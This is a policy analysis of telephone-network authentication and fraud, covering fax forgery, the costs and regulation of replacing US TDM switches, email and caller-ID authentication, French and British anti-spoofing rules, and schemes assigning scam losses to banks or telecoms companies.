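Forged faxes were a known problem long before generative AI. *Hacking Faxes* (2004), a post by the security expert Schneier, described a fake fax. In a comment that year, a reader named Paul Wallich mentioned the many forged release papers that had preceded it. Wallich thought people trusted faxes because they saw the machines as a closed system in which senders couldn't choose what the header said. He knew this was wrong, but he had recently faxed a legal document overseas, although email would have been cheaper, because the printed time and sender details gave it "a veneer of authenticity".

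In 2007 a Kentucky prison facility released a man after it received a fax that purported to come from the state's supreme court. Someone had sent it from a grocery shop. The fax had no letterhead and contained grammatical mistakes, but officials took nearly two weeks to notice the forgery.

The forgery worked despite its bad grammar and missing letterhead because nobody rang the court. A language model would have corrected the grammar, and an image generator could have supplied the letterhead. But AI adds little to the existing risk where staff act on any fax that looks roughly official. It matters more where staff read carefully. A pharmacist may spot a forged prescription by an odd dose or a misused abbreviation, and an insurer's reviewer may notice the same clinical note in several patients' files. A model can avoid errors in doses and abbreviations, and it can write a different note for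 each patient in seconds.

Faxing hides flaws in forged documents. At 98 lines per inch, a signature pasted in from another document looks much like one in ink, and the small errors that sometimes reveal an AI-generated image may disappear along with its watermark. It is reasonable to expect cheaper and more convincing forgeries as a result, based on how the technology works, but the prison case is not evidence for this prediction.

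Some of the expected fraud doesn't need fax. A criminal who bills an insurer for imaginary treatment can upload AI-written records to the insurer's website as easily as fax them. Replacing fax would most hinder outsiders who impersonate a real doctor, court or bank, since they would need to steal a signing key or login instead of typing a name into a header.

A fax also gives the recipient more time to check than a cloned voice does, because no caller posing as a frightened relative is waiting on the line. A pharmacist who receives a faxed prescription can call the doctor on a number from the pharmacy's own records before handing over the drug. This check takes a few minutes of staff time and needs no new equipment. It is weakest in offices that receive hundreds of pages a day, or where software files the pages before anyone reads them.

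## Who pays to replace the old telephone network in the United States

Hospitals keep fax machines partly because their partners still use them, and telephone companies keep TDM switches for a similar reason. Keeping a working switch also saves a company from paying for a new one, while most of the harm from lost signatures falls on callers, recipients and other companies.

### Why each company may wait for the other

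Suppose two companies, North and South, exchange calls over a TDM link, and each would have to spend $3 million to replace its side with IP. (The figures in this example are invented.) If both do, calls keep their signatures, and each company gains $4 million from cheaper upkeep, fewer complaints and customers who answer more calls. If only one does, it must keep equipment for the old link and gains nothing for its $3 million.

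| | South upgrades | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| North upgrades | Each gains $1 million | North loses $3 million, South breaks even |
| North waits | North breaks even, South loses $3 million | Both break even |

Both companies would be better off if both upgraded, but whichever goes first takes a risk. If p is the probability that South will upgrade, North can expect to gain

4p − 3 million dollars,

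which is positive only if p is above 0.75. South makes the same calculation, so two companies that both want to upgrade may wait for years. A common deadline could be enough to get them moving, because each would then expect the other to act.

A deadline without penalties would not be enough if most of the benefit went to customers. For example, an upgrade might cost two companies $3 million each and be worth only $2 million to each of them, but another $5 million to their customers, who would get fewer scam calls and miss fewer real ones. The total benefit of $9 million would exceed the total cost of $6 million, yet each company would lose $1 million. Someone would then have to compel the companies to upgrade, pay them to do it, or make them liable for some of their customers' losses.

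Payments between companies can also give a company a reason to delay upgrading. In the original example, suppose South pays North $1.5 million to handle calls through the old switch, and the payments would end if North upgraded. North would now lose $0.5 million by upgrading, while South would gain $2.5 million. South could offer North a share of that gain, but real companies exchange calls with many others and would have to negotiate many such deals.

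Waiting becomes more expensive over time. NTCA, the rural trade body, told the FCC that TDM equipment is becoming outdated, that spare parts are hard to find, and that technicians who understand the old networks may be even harder to find. Companies that have moved to IP also pay for the old network. The FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025) explains that competitors of the *incumbents* (the local telephone companies that held near-monopolies before 1996) often install gateways to convert their IP calls to TDM before handing them over.

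### The bill by item

The most detailed public estimate, in NTCA's *Ex Parte Notice* (2026), covers only rural companies. The notice is a letter about a meeting with the FCC in February. NTCA bases most of its figures on 1,090 "study areas", the territories that regulators use to work out rural companies' costs and subsidies. The table combines NTCA's estimates with prices from the disputes over caller-ID authentication.

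| Item | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sign calls | $450 to $97,500 a year per company, not including software or certificates | STI-GA |
| New IP switch | $300,000 each; $55 million for all rural areas without one | NTCA |
| Rented internet-based switching instead | $5,000 to set up and $225,000 a year per area | NTCA |
| Conversion equipment | $1,000 to $40,000 per gateway | TelcoBridges, which sells gateways |
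| IP links to distant exchange points | $24,000 a year per area; $26 million a year in all | NTCA |

The $55 million for switches implies that about 183 of the 1,090 areas still need one. A company that rents instead would spend more than the price of a switch within two years. However, this comparison favors buying because it omits the staff and maintenance that an owned switch needs, for which NTCA gives no figure.

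NTCA's totals are much larger than these items. It estimates that rural companies would face $59.5 million in initial costs and $157 million a year after that if they bought their own switches. But $71 million of the yearly cost is for emergency-call and cybersecurity rules that NTCA acknowledges would apply either way. Another $60 million is revenue that rural companies would lose if the FCC ended the charges they collect from other companies, which would save the same amount. Only the remaining $26 million a year would be new spending, on IP links.

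If rural companies rented, the yearly total would be $376 million, including $245 million in rental fees. NTCA reached the $245 million by counting the fee for all 1,090 areas, although it says nearly half its members already use cloud-based platforms for voice calls. If half the areas already pay such fees, new spending on fees would be closer to $120 million.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the large carriers, which own many of the switches that strip signatures. USTelecom warned that one member might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but that was for methods of getting signatures past old switches, not for replacing the switches.

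### The FCC's $13.5 billion estimate of harm

When the FCC proposed in April 2025 to require authentication on old networks, it said that wasted time, nuisance and fraud from robocalls had cost the US economy $13.5 billion "in 2020 alone". The figure comes from the order requiring STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC adopted on 31 March 2020, so it cannot be a count of that year's losses.

In 2020 the agency estimated annual losses of more than $3 billion from wasted time and nuisance and about $10 billion from fraud. The nuisance estimate is equivalent to ten cents for each of 30 billion calls. Five or twenty cents would also be plausible, and would make the total $1.5 billion or $6 billion. The fraud estimate is close to the $10.5 billion that Truecaller, which sells a caller-ID app, estimated in 2019 from a consumer survey.

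The FCC's 2025 notice also puts victims' losses from robocall scams at up to $850 million a year, less than a tenth of the 2020 estimate. The lower figure appears to reflect reported losses, which leave out people who never complain. Surveys can include those people, but they extrapolate from a small number of victims to the whole country, so a few large or misremembered losses can inflate the total. The true total, including unreported fraud, may lie between the two estimates.

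Neither figure separates calls that crossed a TDM link from those that did not. The FCC wrote that "some large portion" of the savings must come from closing the authentication gap, although it was still asking for the data that would show this.

The FCC's notice gives no total cost for adding authentication to old networks. The FCC reasoned that companies must pay for it at some point, so only the timing matters. The main cost it identified of acting now was that a better method might appear after companies had paid for an existing one, and it believed this cost was small. But delay can avoid some of the cost altogether, because a company that replaces its old switch in 2029 never has to buy an authentication add-on for it.

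By NTCA's numbers, rural companies would spend roughly $31.5 million a year on the upgrade if they spread the $55 million for switches over ten years and add $26 million a year for links. To cover that cost, the upgrade would have to prevent 0.2 per cent of the harm if the FCC's estimate of $13.5 billion is right, or 3.7 per cent if the harm is only $850 million. Both percentages look small, but rural companies could not achieve either reduction alone, because their calls also cross other companies' switches.

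### Who can be charged

The TRACED Act, the 2019 law that requires STIR/SHAKEN call authentication, prohibits telephone companies from billing consumers and small businesses for it as a separate line item. The law does not stop companies from raising their ordinary prices, so customers may still pay for the upgrade without seeing it on the bill. The prohibition does not cover larger businesses.

Companies with many customers can raise ordinary prices most easily. NTCA's rural members serve an average of seven locations per square mile, and those that receive federal support must keep their rates reasonably close to urban ones. Landline customers may also cancel and use mobile phones if their bills rise, leaving fewer people to pay for the same switch.

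Telephone companies also charge each other. When someone makes a long-distance call, the long-distance company may pay *access charges* to the local companies at either end. In 2011 the FCC decided to replace these charges with *bill-and-keep*, under which each company recovers its costs from its own customers. According to NTCA, the FCC has so far completed the change only for certain charges for delivering calls and some charges for toll-free calls.

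The federal Universal Service Fund could also pay for part of the upgrade. Its programme for areas that are expensive to serve has an annual budget of $4.5 billion, according to the FCC's *Reforming the High-Cost Program for an All-IP Future* (2026). Telecoms companies contribute a share of their interstate and international revenue to the fund and generally pass some of this on to customers, so phone users across the country would share the cost if the fund paid for rural IP links. NTCA's figure of $26 million a year for the links is about 0.6 per cent of the programme's budget, so the links are affordable. The larger dispute is over who replaces the revenue that rural companies get from the old system.

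### The proposal to end TDM connection duties

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the larger incumbents to let other telephone companies connect directly to their networks at any technically feasible point. The incumbents must also make room in their buildings for the equipment those companies need. In October 2025 the FCC proposed to end both duties by 31 December 2028.

The FCC argues that the duties force incumbents to maintain expensive, outdated equipment and may discourage investment in modern services. Congress imposed them when incumbents controlled 99.7 per cent of the local telephone market. Their old-style lines now make up 3.1 per cent of the whole voice market, and about three-quarters of residential landline service already uses IP. But that figure describes customers' lines, and a call between two IP customers can still cross a TDM link between their companies.

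The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that supports the proposal, says the rules require incumbents to keep TDM switches running so that rural companies and competitors can serve their customers. INCOMPAS (2026), the trade body for competitors, replies that TDM survives because of business interests, not the connection duties.

Current law gives both sides some support. An incumbent must accept a direct TDM connection when a competitor requests one, so it cannot switch off its old equipment at will. But the FCC has never applied this duty to IP telephone traffic, so a competitor that has already upgraded has a right to a TDM link but not to an IP one. If incumbents were keeping TDM only because the law required it, they would probably offer IP links readily to companies that asked.

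Ending the TDM duties would remove one reason to keep old switches, but it would not require anyone to offer an IP link. A more general duty to connect "directly or indirectly" would remain, and an incumbent might satisfy it by telling a rural company to connect through a third company. The FCC has asked what rules, if any, should replace the current ones.

In its *Reply Comments* (2026), NTCA supports ending the TDM duties only after a clear and legally sound framework for IP connections is in place. It proposes that each company offer an IP connection in at least one default location in every state where it exchanges calls, or pay to carry the calls to and from that location. Companies could agree to other arrangements, and the FCC would settle disputes. An additional rule would limit how far rural companies with universal service obligations must carry calls.

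The place where carriers exchange calls determines who pays to carry them there. Rural companies now generally carry calls only to a point near the edge of their own territory, and larger companies pay for much of the remaining distance. NTCA warns that if the large carriers exchanged IP calls only in a few big cities, rural companies might have to carry calls to connection points hundreds or even thousands of miles away. The current arrangement spreads that cost among many more customers.

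NTCA has some reason to doubt that large companies will solve this voluntarily. Calls to rural areas failed so often in the past that Congress passed a law to address the problem after the FCC had made several attempts. The concern extends beyond rural areas. The Competitive Carriers Association says that a week before the FCC's vote, it joined INCOMPAS, NTCA and the cable industry's NCTA in asking the agency to protect existing connection arrangements (CCA, 2025).

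### The proposal to end charges between companies

On 18 February 2026 the FCC proposed to move all remaining access charges to bill-and-keep, under which companies recover their costs from their own customers. The proposed transition would take 24 months, according to Mondaq's *FCC Launches Sweeping All-IP Future Rulemaking*. The FCC therefore also asked about phasing out CAF ICC, a universal service payment that replaces access revenue rural companies lost in earlier reforms.

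The FCC's argument resembles the version of the North and South example in which one company earns money from the old link. The FCC says some companies still use TDM equipment "potentially due in part to regulatory incentives" in the system of charges, a point it repeated in a separate order in March. The International Center for Law & Economics makes the same point more firmly. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Reforming Legacy Rules for an All-IP Future* (2026) asks the FCC to end all these charges, along with any other government funding for rural telephone companies.

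NTCA argues that access charges have instead encouraged upgrades in rural areas, where predictable income has helped companies pay for IP equipment. Nearly 90 per cent of its members now have IP switching, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the charges have stopped them from upgrading. This doesn't prove that the charges caused the upgrades, since worn-out equipment and demand for broadband would also have led companies to switch to IP. The FCC's theory may apply better to companies that collect fees for relaying other companies' calls, but the FCC qualifies it with "potentially" and "in part", which makes it a tentative basis for removing a rural company's income.

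NTCA estimates that some of its members would have to charge customers hundreds of dollars more per line each year if both the charges and CAF ICC ended. An extra $200 a year would add nearly $17 to a monthly bill. For comparison, the consultancy JSI reports that the FCC proposes to assume a household line charge of $6.50 a month when it calculates another rural subsidy.

An increase of $200 a line each year is plausible for a few very small companies, but not as the typical result of losing access charges alone. NTCA puts that loss at $60 million a year. It would average $200 a line only if rural companies had just 300,000 lines in total, or about 275 per study area, but NTCA says that small providers serve millions of rural consumers. Losing CAF ICC as well would raise the average, and NTCA says only that increases of this size would occur "in some cases". The FCC could address those cases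 without preserving every payment.

NTCA proposes keeping CAF ICC and renaming it the IP Transition Fund. The new name would not by itself lead companies to replace their switches, and the fund would do more for authentication if companies had to spend the money on IP switches and links, and if payments fell once these were working.

Neither proposal seems to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The FCC invited the industry to submit a joint plan (*Wireline Competition Bureau to Host a Workshop on IP Transition Proceedings*, 2026) and held a two-day workshop in July. NTCA reported broad agreement there that the move to IP was inevitable and necessary, but in October rural carriers were still objecting to their share of the cost. The FCC also planned to vote on a two-year extension of one rural support programme that was due to expire at the end of 2026 (Law360, *FCC To Vote On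 Extending Rural Broadband Support Fund*).

### Are rural companies the holdouts?

Most small rural telephone companies appear to have already bought the main equipment for a new network, even though they have the fewest customers to pay for it. NTCA, which represents such companies, told the FCC in July 2025 that fibre connected 86 per cent of its members' customers and that 83 per cent of members had IP switching. By February 2026, the share with IP switching was close to 90 per cent.

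These figures come from a trade body with an interest in the result, and they don't measure how many calls use IP from end to end. A fibre line can serve a customer whose calls still pass through a TDM switch. More than one in ten of the trade body's members lack IP switching, so some of the old equipment belongs to rural companies themselves.

For many of the other rural companies, the old equipment is farther along the route, in tandem switches owned by larger companies. NTCA says these switches are most often TDM, so a clinic's call can leave a rural company's modern switch with a valid signature and lose that signature at the next company. Buying another switch would not allow the rural company to prevent this.

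NTCA's members say they have asked larger companies for direct IP connections and been told these were unavailable for "a vague mix of technical and/or regulatory reasons". NTCA does not say how many requests its members made or which companies refused, and some of the technical reasons may have been sound. But the account fits the low share of signed calls that TNS found on routes involving smaller carriers, and it explains why rural companies with IP switches still send so many calls over TDM.

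Large carriers are also still retiring their old lines, which requires the FCC's permission. In June 2026 the agency allowed AT&T to end copper-based voice service at more than 184,000 locations in California, but in September it paused a similar plan by Verizon (Hearn, 2026, *FCC Hits Pause on Verizon’s Copper Retirement Plan*). Copper lines are different from the TDM links between companies, so retiring them does not guarantee that a signature will survive. But a large carrier can fairly blame regulators for some of the delay, while a rural company with an IP switch may be waiting for the large carrier.

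## Other ways to make networks upgrade: refusing unverified traffic and assigning losses

A rural telephone company cannot force a larger one to replace a TDM switch, and US regulators have not settled who should pay for the work. Companies that receive traffic can press those that lag behind to upgrade by refusing traffic without proof of origin, or a regulator can do so by making companies pay for the fraud that reaches their customers.

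### How Gmail came to refuse unauthenticated mail

Email also began without sender authentication. Three later standards added it, all using the domain name system (DNS), a public directory where the owner of an internet domain can publish information about that domain.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain owner publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. If a clinic lists two servers and a message in its name comes from a third, the check fails. But SPF checks a return address that recipients don't normally see, so a scammer can pass by using his own domain there and the clinic's in the visible "From" line. Forwarded mail often fails, because the forwarding server isn't on the clinic's list.

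With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the clinic's server digitally signs the text and some header lines, and the clinic publishes the public key in DNS. The signature usually survives forwarding, though it breaks if a mailing list adds a footer. Like SPF, DKIM does not require the domain it checks to match the one in the "From" line.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) adds that requirement. A message passes if the visible domain matches one that has passed SPF or DKIM. The clinic can also publish an instruction to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail, and ask for reports that help it spot impersonators.

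Google sped up the adoption of email authentication by first requiring it for all mail to Gmail addresses. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75 per cent. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. Bulk senders may still set their DMARC instruction to "none", which means they request no action from the recipient's server against forgeries.

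At first, Google slowed down mail that broke the rules and returned error codes identifying the failed check. Since November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, it has stepped up enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections. Senders had 21 months to correct their settings before this stricter phase.

Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion, and 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice. These are Google's figures, reported in a Forbes article and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If the 65 per cent and the 265 billion use the same baseline, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived that year. Valimail, which sells email authentication, saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024.

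The rules seem to have placed little burden on small senders. Mailgun, an email delivery company, reports that many of them had little to update, although 37 per cent of the senders it surveyed had never heard of the requirements.

None of these figures measures fraud, and a scammer can still authenticate mail from a lookalike domain.

### France cuts off unauthenticated calls

France has applied the same idea to telephone calls. A law of July 2020 requires telephone companies to authenticate calling numbers and cut off calls that fail. The companies chose a version of STIR/SHAKEN, but the mid-2023 deadline passed without enforcement, according to media reports cited in Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024). The rollout began in October 2024. At first it covered only calls from or to landlines, although most fraudulent calls go to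 mobiles, as UFC-Que Choisir complained in *DEUX MESURES EFFICACES POUR LES CONSOMMATEURS* (2025). Further duties for mobile networks began in January 2025, according to Mobile Europe.

Complaints have risen since then. The French regulator, Arcep, received 531 reports of number spoofing in 2023 and more than 19,000 in 2025, according to its *Combatting scam calls*. Many came from people who were getting angry calls from strangers because scammers had spoofed their numbers. The Connexion's *Reports of scam calls in France more than double in a year* (2026) reports a 113 per cent rise in 2025 in the broader category of unwanted or abusive calls and messages.

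These figures don't prove that the cut-off failed, because they count complaints rather than calls, and more people may have learned where to complain. The Connexion's *New rules aim to stop ‘spoofing’ calls in France* also reports that scammers largely got round the October 2024 rules by operating from abroad. French phone companies could not always tell a scammer abroad from a French customer on holiday, so they let through foreign calls that showed French mobile numbers. To use this gap, a scammer has to show a French mobile number, which often belongs to somebody who will complain. The cut-off may therefore have reduced spoofing inside France while increasing complaints, but Arcep has not published a measurement of either effect.

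Arcep responded by hiding numbers instead of cutting off more calls. Since 1 January 2026, calls from abroad with an unverified French mobile number have had to appear as "No caller ID". The rule will not apply on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin until 2028 because of local roaming agreements. According to Arcep's *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025), companies could already authenticate more than 80 per cent of calls from French customers abroad at the end of 2025. The rule should therefore hide the number on fewer than one in five of these calls.

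France also has old equipment that cannot pass on signatures. Arcep likewise recommends letting calls that cross it through without showing a number. The company must record the reason and tell Arcep what it is doing to fix the problem. This is less disruptive for callers than blocking calls that take an old route, and it still prevents a scammer from using that route to show a bank's number.

Arcep also requires originating companies to list in each customer's contract the numbers the customer may display, and to block calls that display any other number. The same rule would have stopped the New Hampshire robocalls at Lingo if Lingo had checked the list. In January 2026 Arcep opened an enquiry into every company allowed to assign French numbers, to find out who is carrying the spoofed calls.

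### Britain blocks calls at the border

Britain considered a similar system but decided against it for the time being in February 2024. The regulator, Ofcom, had suggested in April 2023 that telephone companies sign calls from British numbers and, by default, refuse any that arrived unsigned. Foreign companies would have had no duty to sign, so the British company that let a foreign call in could have vouched only for its own identity. Signatures also could not have distinguished British travellers from scammers who spoofed British mobile numbers.

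Ofcom's other reason was cost. It called authentication "complex, costly and time-consuming" but gave no estimate in pounds. It relied on evidence from telephone companies, which warned that the expense might drive some smaller firms out of business. Comms Council UK, a trade body, said the American rollout was considered late and over budget. Consumer groups had generally supported the plan. Ofcom may have been right that other measures were cheaper, but outsiders can't check this without a figure, and the companies that supplied the evidence would have had to pay for authentication. Ofcom said it might reconsider if scam calls did not fall soon enough.

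Britain uses an alternative that doesn't need signatures. A call that arrives over an international link but shows a British landline number is usually spoofed, so the first British company to receive it can block it, with a few exceptions. This has applied since May 2023 to the *network number*, which identifies a call's origin to telephone companies, and since January 2025 to the *presentation number*, which the recipient sees.

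The early results were good. BT stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month after it began blocking. Calls to TalkTalk's contact centres fell by about 60 per cent, presumably because fewer customers had scam calls to report. Major companies now block around 1 per cent of all calls entering their networks, according to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026).

As in France, scammers appear to have switched to mobile numbers, which the rules exempted to protect travellers. When Ofcom asked the British mobile networks for data in early 2026, they were receiving about six times as many calls from abroad with British mobile numbers as they knew to be genuine. Estimates from individual networks ranged from four to thirteen times. Some of the unexplained calls come from legitimate internet services that use British mobile numbers, but Ofcom thinks it likely that criminals make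 tens or hundreds of millions of spoofed calls a year.

From 15 July 2027, British companies will have to show such calls as "withheld" unless they arrive by a route that verifies the number. 4G and 5G roaming verifies it automatically by sending the call through the traveller's home network, but older 2G and 3G roaming often doesn't. Ofcom rejected blocking the calls outright because that would have cut off some genuine travellers. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia check in real time whether a customer is abroad, but Ofcom thought such checks would cost too much in Britain for a shrinking number of 2G and 3G calls.

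The change will help most when a scammer impersonates someone the victim knows. If he calls a mother from abroad using her daughter's number, her phone will no longer match the number to her address book and show the daughter's name. But if the daughter really is abroad on an old network, her call will look the same as the scammer's. If the mother's phone is set to reject anonymous calls, she will miss both.

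Hiding the number helps less against scammers who pose as strangers. In Ofcom's survey in February 2026, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17 per cent for a withheld number and 8 per cent for an unfamiliar foreign one. On these figures, hiding a scammer's fake British mobile number would lose him less than a third of his answered calls, and he would still get more answers than if his real country code appeared.

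Loss figures give some support to the British approach. Ofcom cites estimates from UK Finance, the banking trade body, for scams in which victims make the payment themselves. Telephone networks enabled 44 per cent of the £485 million lost in 2022 (about £213 million) and 28 per cent of the £576 million lost in 2025 (about £160 million). Phone-enabled losses fell by about a quarter, while other losses rose by about half. Border blocking may have contributed, but banks also changed their checks during this period, and some criminals may have moved online.

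### The end of Britain's old telephone network

Britain is also removing the old equipment. BT plans to close its traditional telephone network on 31 January 2027, a date postponed from the end of 2025. In September, fewer than 1.5 million lines still had to move off the network, according to *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026).

The main risk is to people who depend on their lines for more than conversation, such as elderly and disabled people whose alarm pendants may not work with a digital service. Households that miss the deadline will get a temporary emergency voice service, and Openreach, BT's network arm, will keep their broadband running where it can. Openreach will charge telephone companies at least £35 a month per line before tax, which gives them a reason to move customers quickly. Business lines lack the same protection,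 so a forgotten line to a lift phone, fire alarm or payment terminal could stop working. Telecompaper's *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown* (2026) reports that the minister has asked the heads of BT, Virgin Media and KCOM for assurances about vulnerable customers.

The closure will remove one of the main technical obstacles to signed calls, although Britain has no current plan to require them. The United States requires signatures but has no date for closing the switches that remove them from calls.

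### Who pays for a scam

A regulator can also leave the choice of technology to companies and make them pay when fraud succeeds. This works only if the company that could prevent the loss is among those that pay. Suppose a telephone company could prevent £3 million of scam losses by spending £2 million. (The figures are invented.) If banks must refund the victims, banks gain £3 million from the upgrade and the telephone company loses £2 million. If the telephone company had to bear a share *s* of the losses, it would gain

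3*s* − 2 million pounds

by upgrading, which is positive only if *s* is above two-thirds. Even an equal split between banks and telephone companies would not produce this upgrade, although its benefits exceed its cost.

Since 7 October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most people whom a scammer tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, and telephone companies pay nothing. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

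Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, can make telephone companies pay for scam losses. If a scammer uses a fake website to steal someone's login and empties the account, the bank bears the full loss if it failed in any of its duties, such as sending an alert about the payment. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed in its own, such as filtering texts with known malicious links, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The telephone company's duties cover only texts, so the framework gives it no new reason to act against scams that involve only a voice call.

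Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It allows the government to impose duties on banks, telecoms companies and online platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties that can exceed A$50 million. Victims can claim compensation from companies that broke their duties, but have no automatic right to a refund.

European Union negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, but the rules do not apply yet. A bank will have to refund a customer if a scammer pretended to be that bank and the customer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Online platforms may have to reimburse banks if they knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Telephone companies seem to be required to cooperate with banks but not to reimburse them.

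In October 2024, France's highest civil court ruled in favour of a customer whom a fake bank adviser had deceived with a spoofed number. UFC-Que Choisir summarises the ruling as meaning that banks must refund such victims. The Connexion's *Telecom security scrutinised in France after court ruling* reports consultations on whether telephone companies should help compensate them.

The schemes would treat the mother in the cloned-voice example very differently if she sent money by bank transfer.

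| Scheme | Would she get her money back? | Could a telephone company have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably, up to £85,000 | No |
| Singapore | No, because she made the payment herself | Yes, but only for failures over texts |
| Australia | Only if a company with duties under the law broke them | Yes |
| European Union | No, because the scammer posed as her daughter, not her bank | Apparently not |

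The best evidence on behaviour comes from Britain, where refunds increased. In the rule's first three months, banks returned 86 per cent of the money lost in cases it covered. UK Finance reported a share of about 66 per cent for cases closed in 2022, though the two groups of cases differ. The rule also gave receiving banks a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. A separate legal change in the month the rule took effect let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which can stop a scam but also delays some honest payments. Total losses rose to £576 million in 2025, so there is no sign that refunds have reduced fraud overall. Little evidence seems to have been published so far on how Singapore's framework has changed companies' behaviour.

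### The American chip-card precedent

Shops and banks in the United States once faced a problem similar to that of two telephone companies connected by a TDM link, because a chip card prevents counterfeiting only if the bank issues one and the shop has a terminal that reads it. From October 2015, the card networks made whichever side had not adopted chips bear the loss from counterfeit cards. Petrol stations, where new pumps were expensive, eventually had until April 2021 to adopt them.

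The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Chips don't protect purchases made by typing a card number into a website, so criminals could switch to online fraud. Total card fraud rose by about 6 per cent. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the new rule did not cause all of the increase.

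A similar rule for telephone calls would charge scam losses to the company whose old switch removed the signature. This would give the company a strong reason to upgrade, but the rule would be harder to apply than the one for cards. Card records show whether a terminal read the chip, but nobody can tell from an unsigned call which company removed the signature, or whether the call was ever signed. The victim's bank would also have to show that the signature would have prevented the payment, and a scammer who rented a number could have had a valid signature.

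### Costs, speed and people cut off

The measures differ in how quickly they work and which honest people they affect.

| Measure | Who pays first | Time to take effect | Honest people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's rules | Bulk senders | 4 months from announcement to first limits, about 2 years to stricter rejection | Organisations with faulty email settings |
| French cut-off | Telephone companies | More than 4 years from law to rollout | Callers whose signatures get lost on the way |
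| British number hiding | Companies that bring in foreign calls | 1 year from decision | Travellers on older networks |
| British bank refunds | Banks | About 16 months from the first policy decision | Customers whose payments banks delay |
| US chip cards | Banks and shops | About 4 years from the first announcement | Small shops with old terminals |

Gmail could move quickly partly because its rules were so easy for senders to follow. A clinic can usually publish the necessary DNS records in an afternoon, while a telephone company may have to replace a switch and renegotiate its connections. The clinic can also fix most email problems itself, because its mail server normally delivers directly to Google's. But if an intermediate telephone company strips the signature from the clinic's call, the clinic can do nothing about it.

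Forwarded email is the closest equivalent to a call that crosses a TDM link. Some forwarding services attach a record, called ARC, of whether a message passed its earlier checks. Google does not automatically accept a favourable record. It runs its own check on the message, which may still carry a valid DKIM signature. A telephone company receiving a call from a TDM link usually has no original signature to check.

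Refusing unverified traffic also does less harm in email than on the telephone network. A rejected sender gets an error message and can try again, and Gmail can put a doubtful message in the spam folder. A refused call may be about an emergency, and the caller may not know why it failed. Telephone companies generally have a legal duty to connect calls, with exceptions for suspected fraud, while an email provider can largely set its own terms.

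Market power also affects whether a company can refuse unverified traffic. Most businesses need to reach Gmail users, so they follow Google's rules. A medium-sized American telephone company that refused unsigned calls would lose many customers to competitors that still delivered them. A regulator can remove this problem by imposing the same rule on every company at once, as France did, but it is then responsible for the legitimate calls that don't get through. Google's power has a drawback too, because a private company decides whose mail is delivered, and a small organisation that it rejects by mistake may have nowhere to appeal.

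Hiding the numbers on some unsigned calls would be a milder first step for the United States than refusing those calls. But if American companies hid the number on every unsigned call, nearly half of all calls would arrive without one, judging by TransNexus's figures. People would have to answer anonymous calls or miss many genuine ones, and people whose telephone companies depend on old switches would suffer most. The British and French rules are less disruptive because they apply mainly to calls from abroad that show a domestic mobile number, and newer roaming technology is steadily reducing the number of honest callers they affect.

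## How much AI-enabled fraud an upgrade could prevent

Replacing the remaining TDM switches would give more calls a signature that the recipient's telephone company can check. How much AI-enabled fraud this would prevent depends on how much of that fraud arrives by telephone and how often it relies on a false number.

### Fraud losses by contact method

Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects these reports and asks how the scammer first made contact. The table combines the FTC's share of reports for each contact method with the dollar amounts in Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

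| First contact | Reported losses, 2025 | Share of reports that mention a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | $2.1 billion | 28% |
| Website or app | $1.1 billion | 31% |
| Phone call | $1.1 billion | 11% |
| Text message | $639 million | 7% |
| Email | $569 million | 10% |

These losses add up to about $5.5 billion, roughly a third of the total. The rest comes from reports that name another contact method or none. Calls account for about 20 per cent of the $5.5 billion, and calls and texts together for 32 per cent.

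Scam texts are common but seldom lead to a reported loss. The FTC told Congress in March 2026 that text messages were the most frequently reported form of first contact. Fewer of the people who lose money are contacted by phone call, but they tend to lose more. Calls were also the costliest form of contact for people aged 80 and over, while social media was the costliest for every younger age group.

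Fraud has been growing fastest on channels other than the telephone. Reported losses that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. In the National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), complaints that began with a phone call fell by 42 per cent in a year, while those that began on the web rose by 36 per cent. The league analysed only 1,376 complaints and warns that they do not represent victims nationally, but the trend fits the FTC's data.

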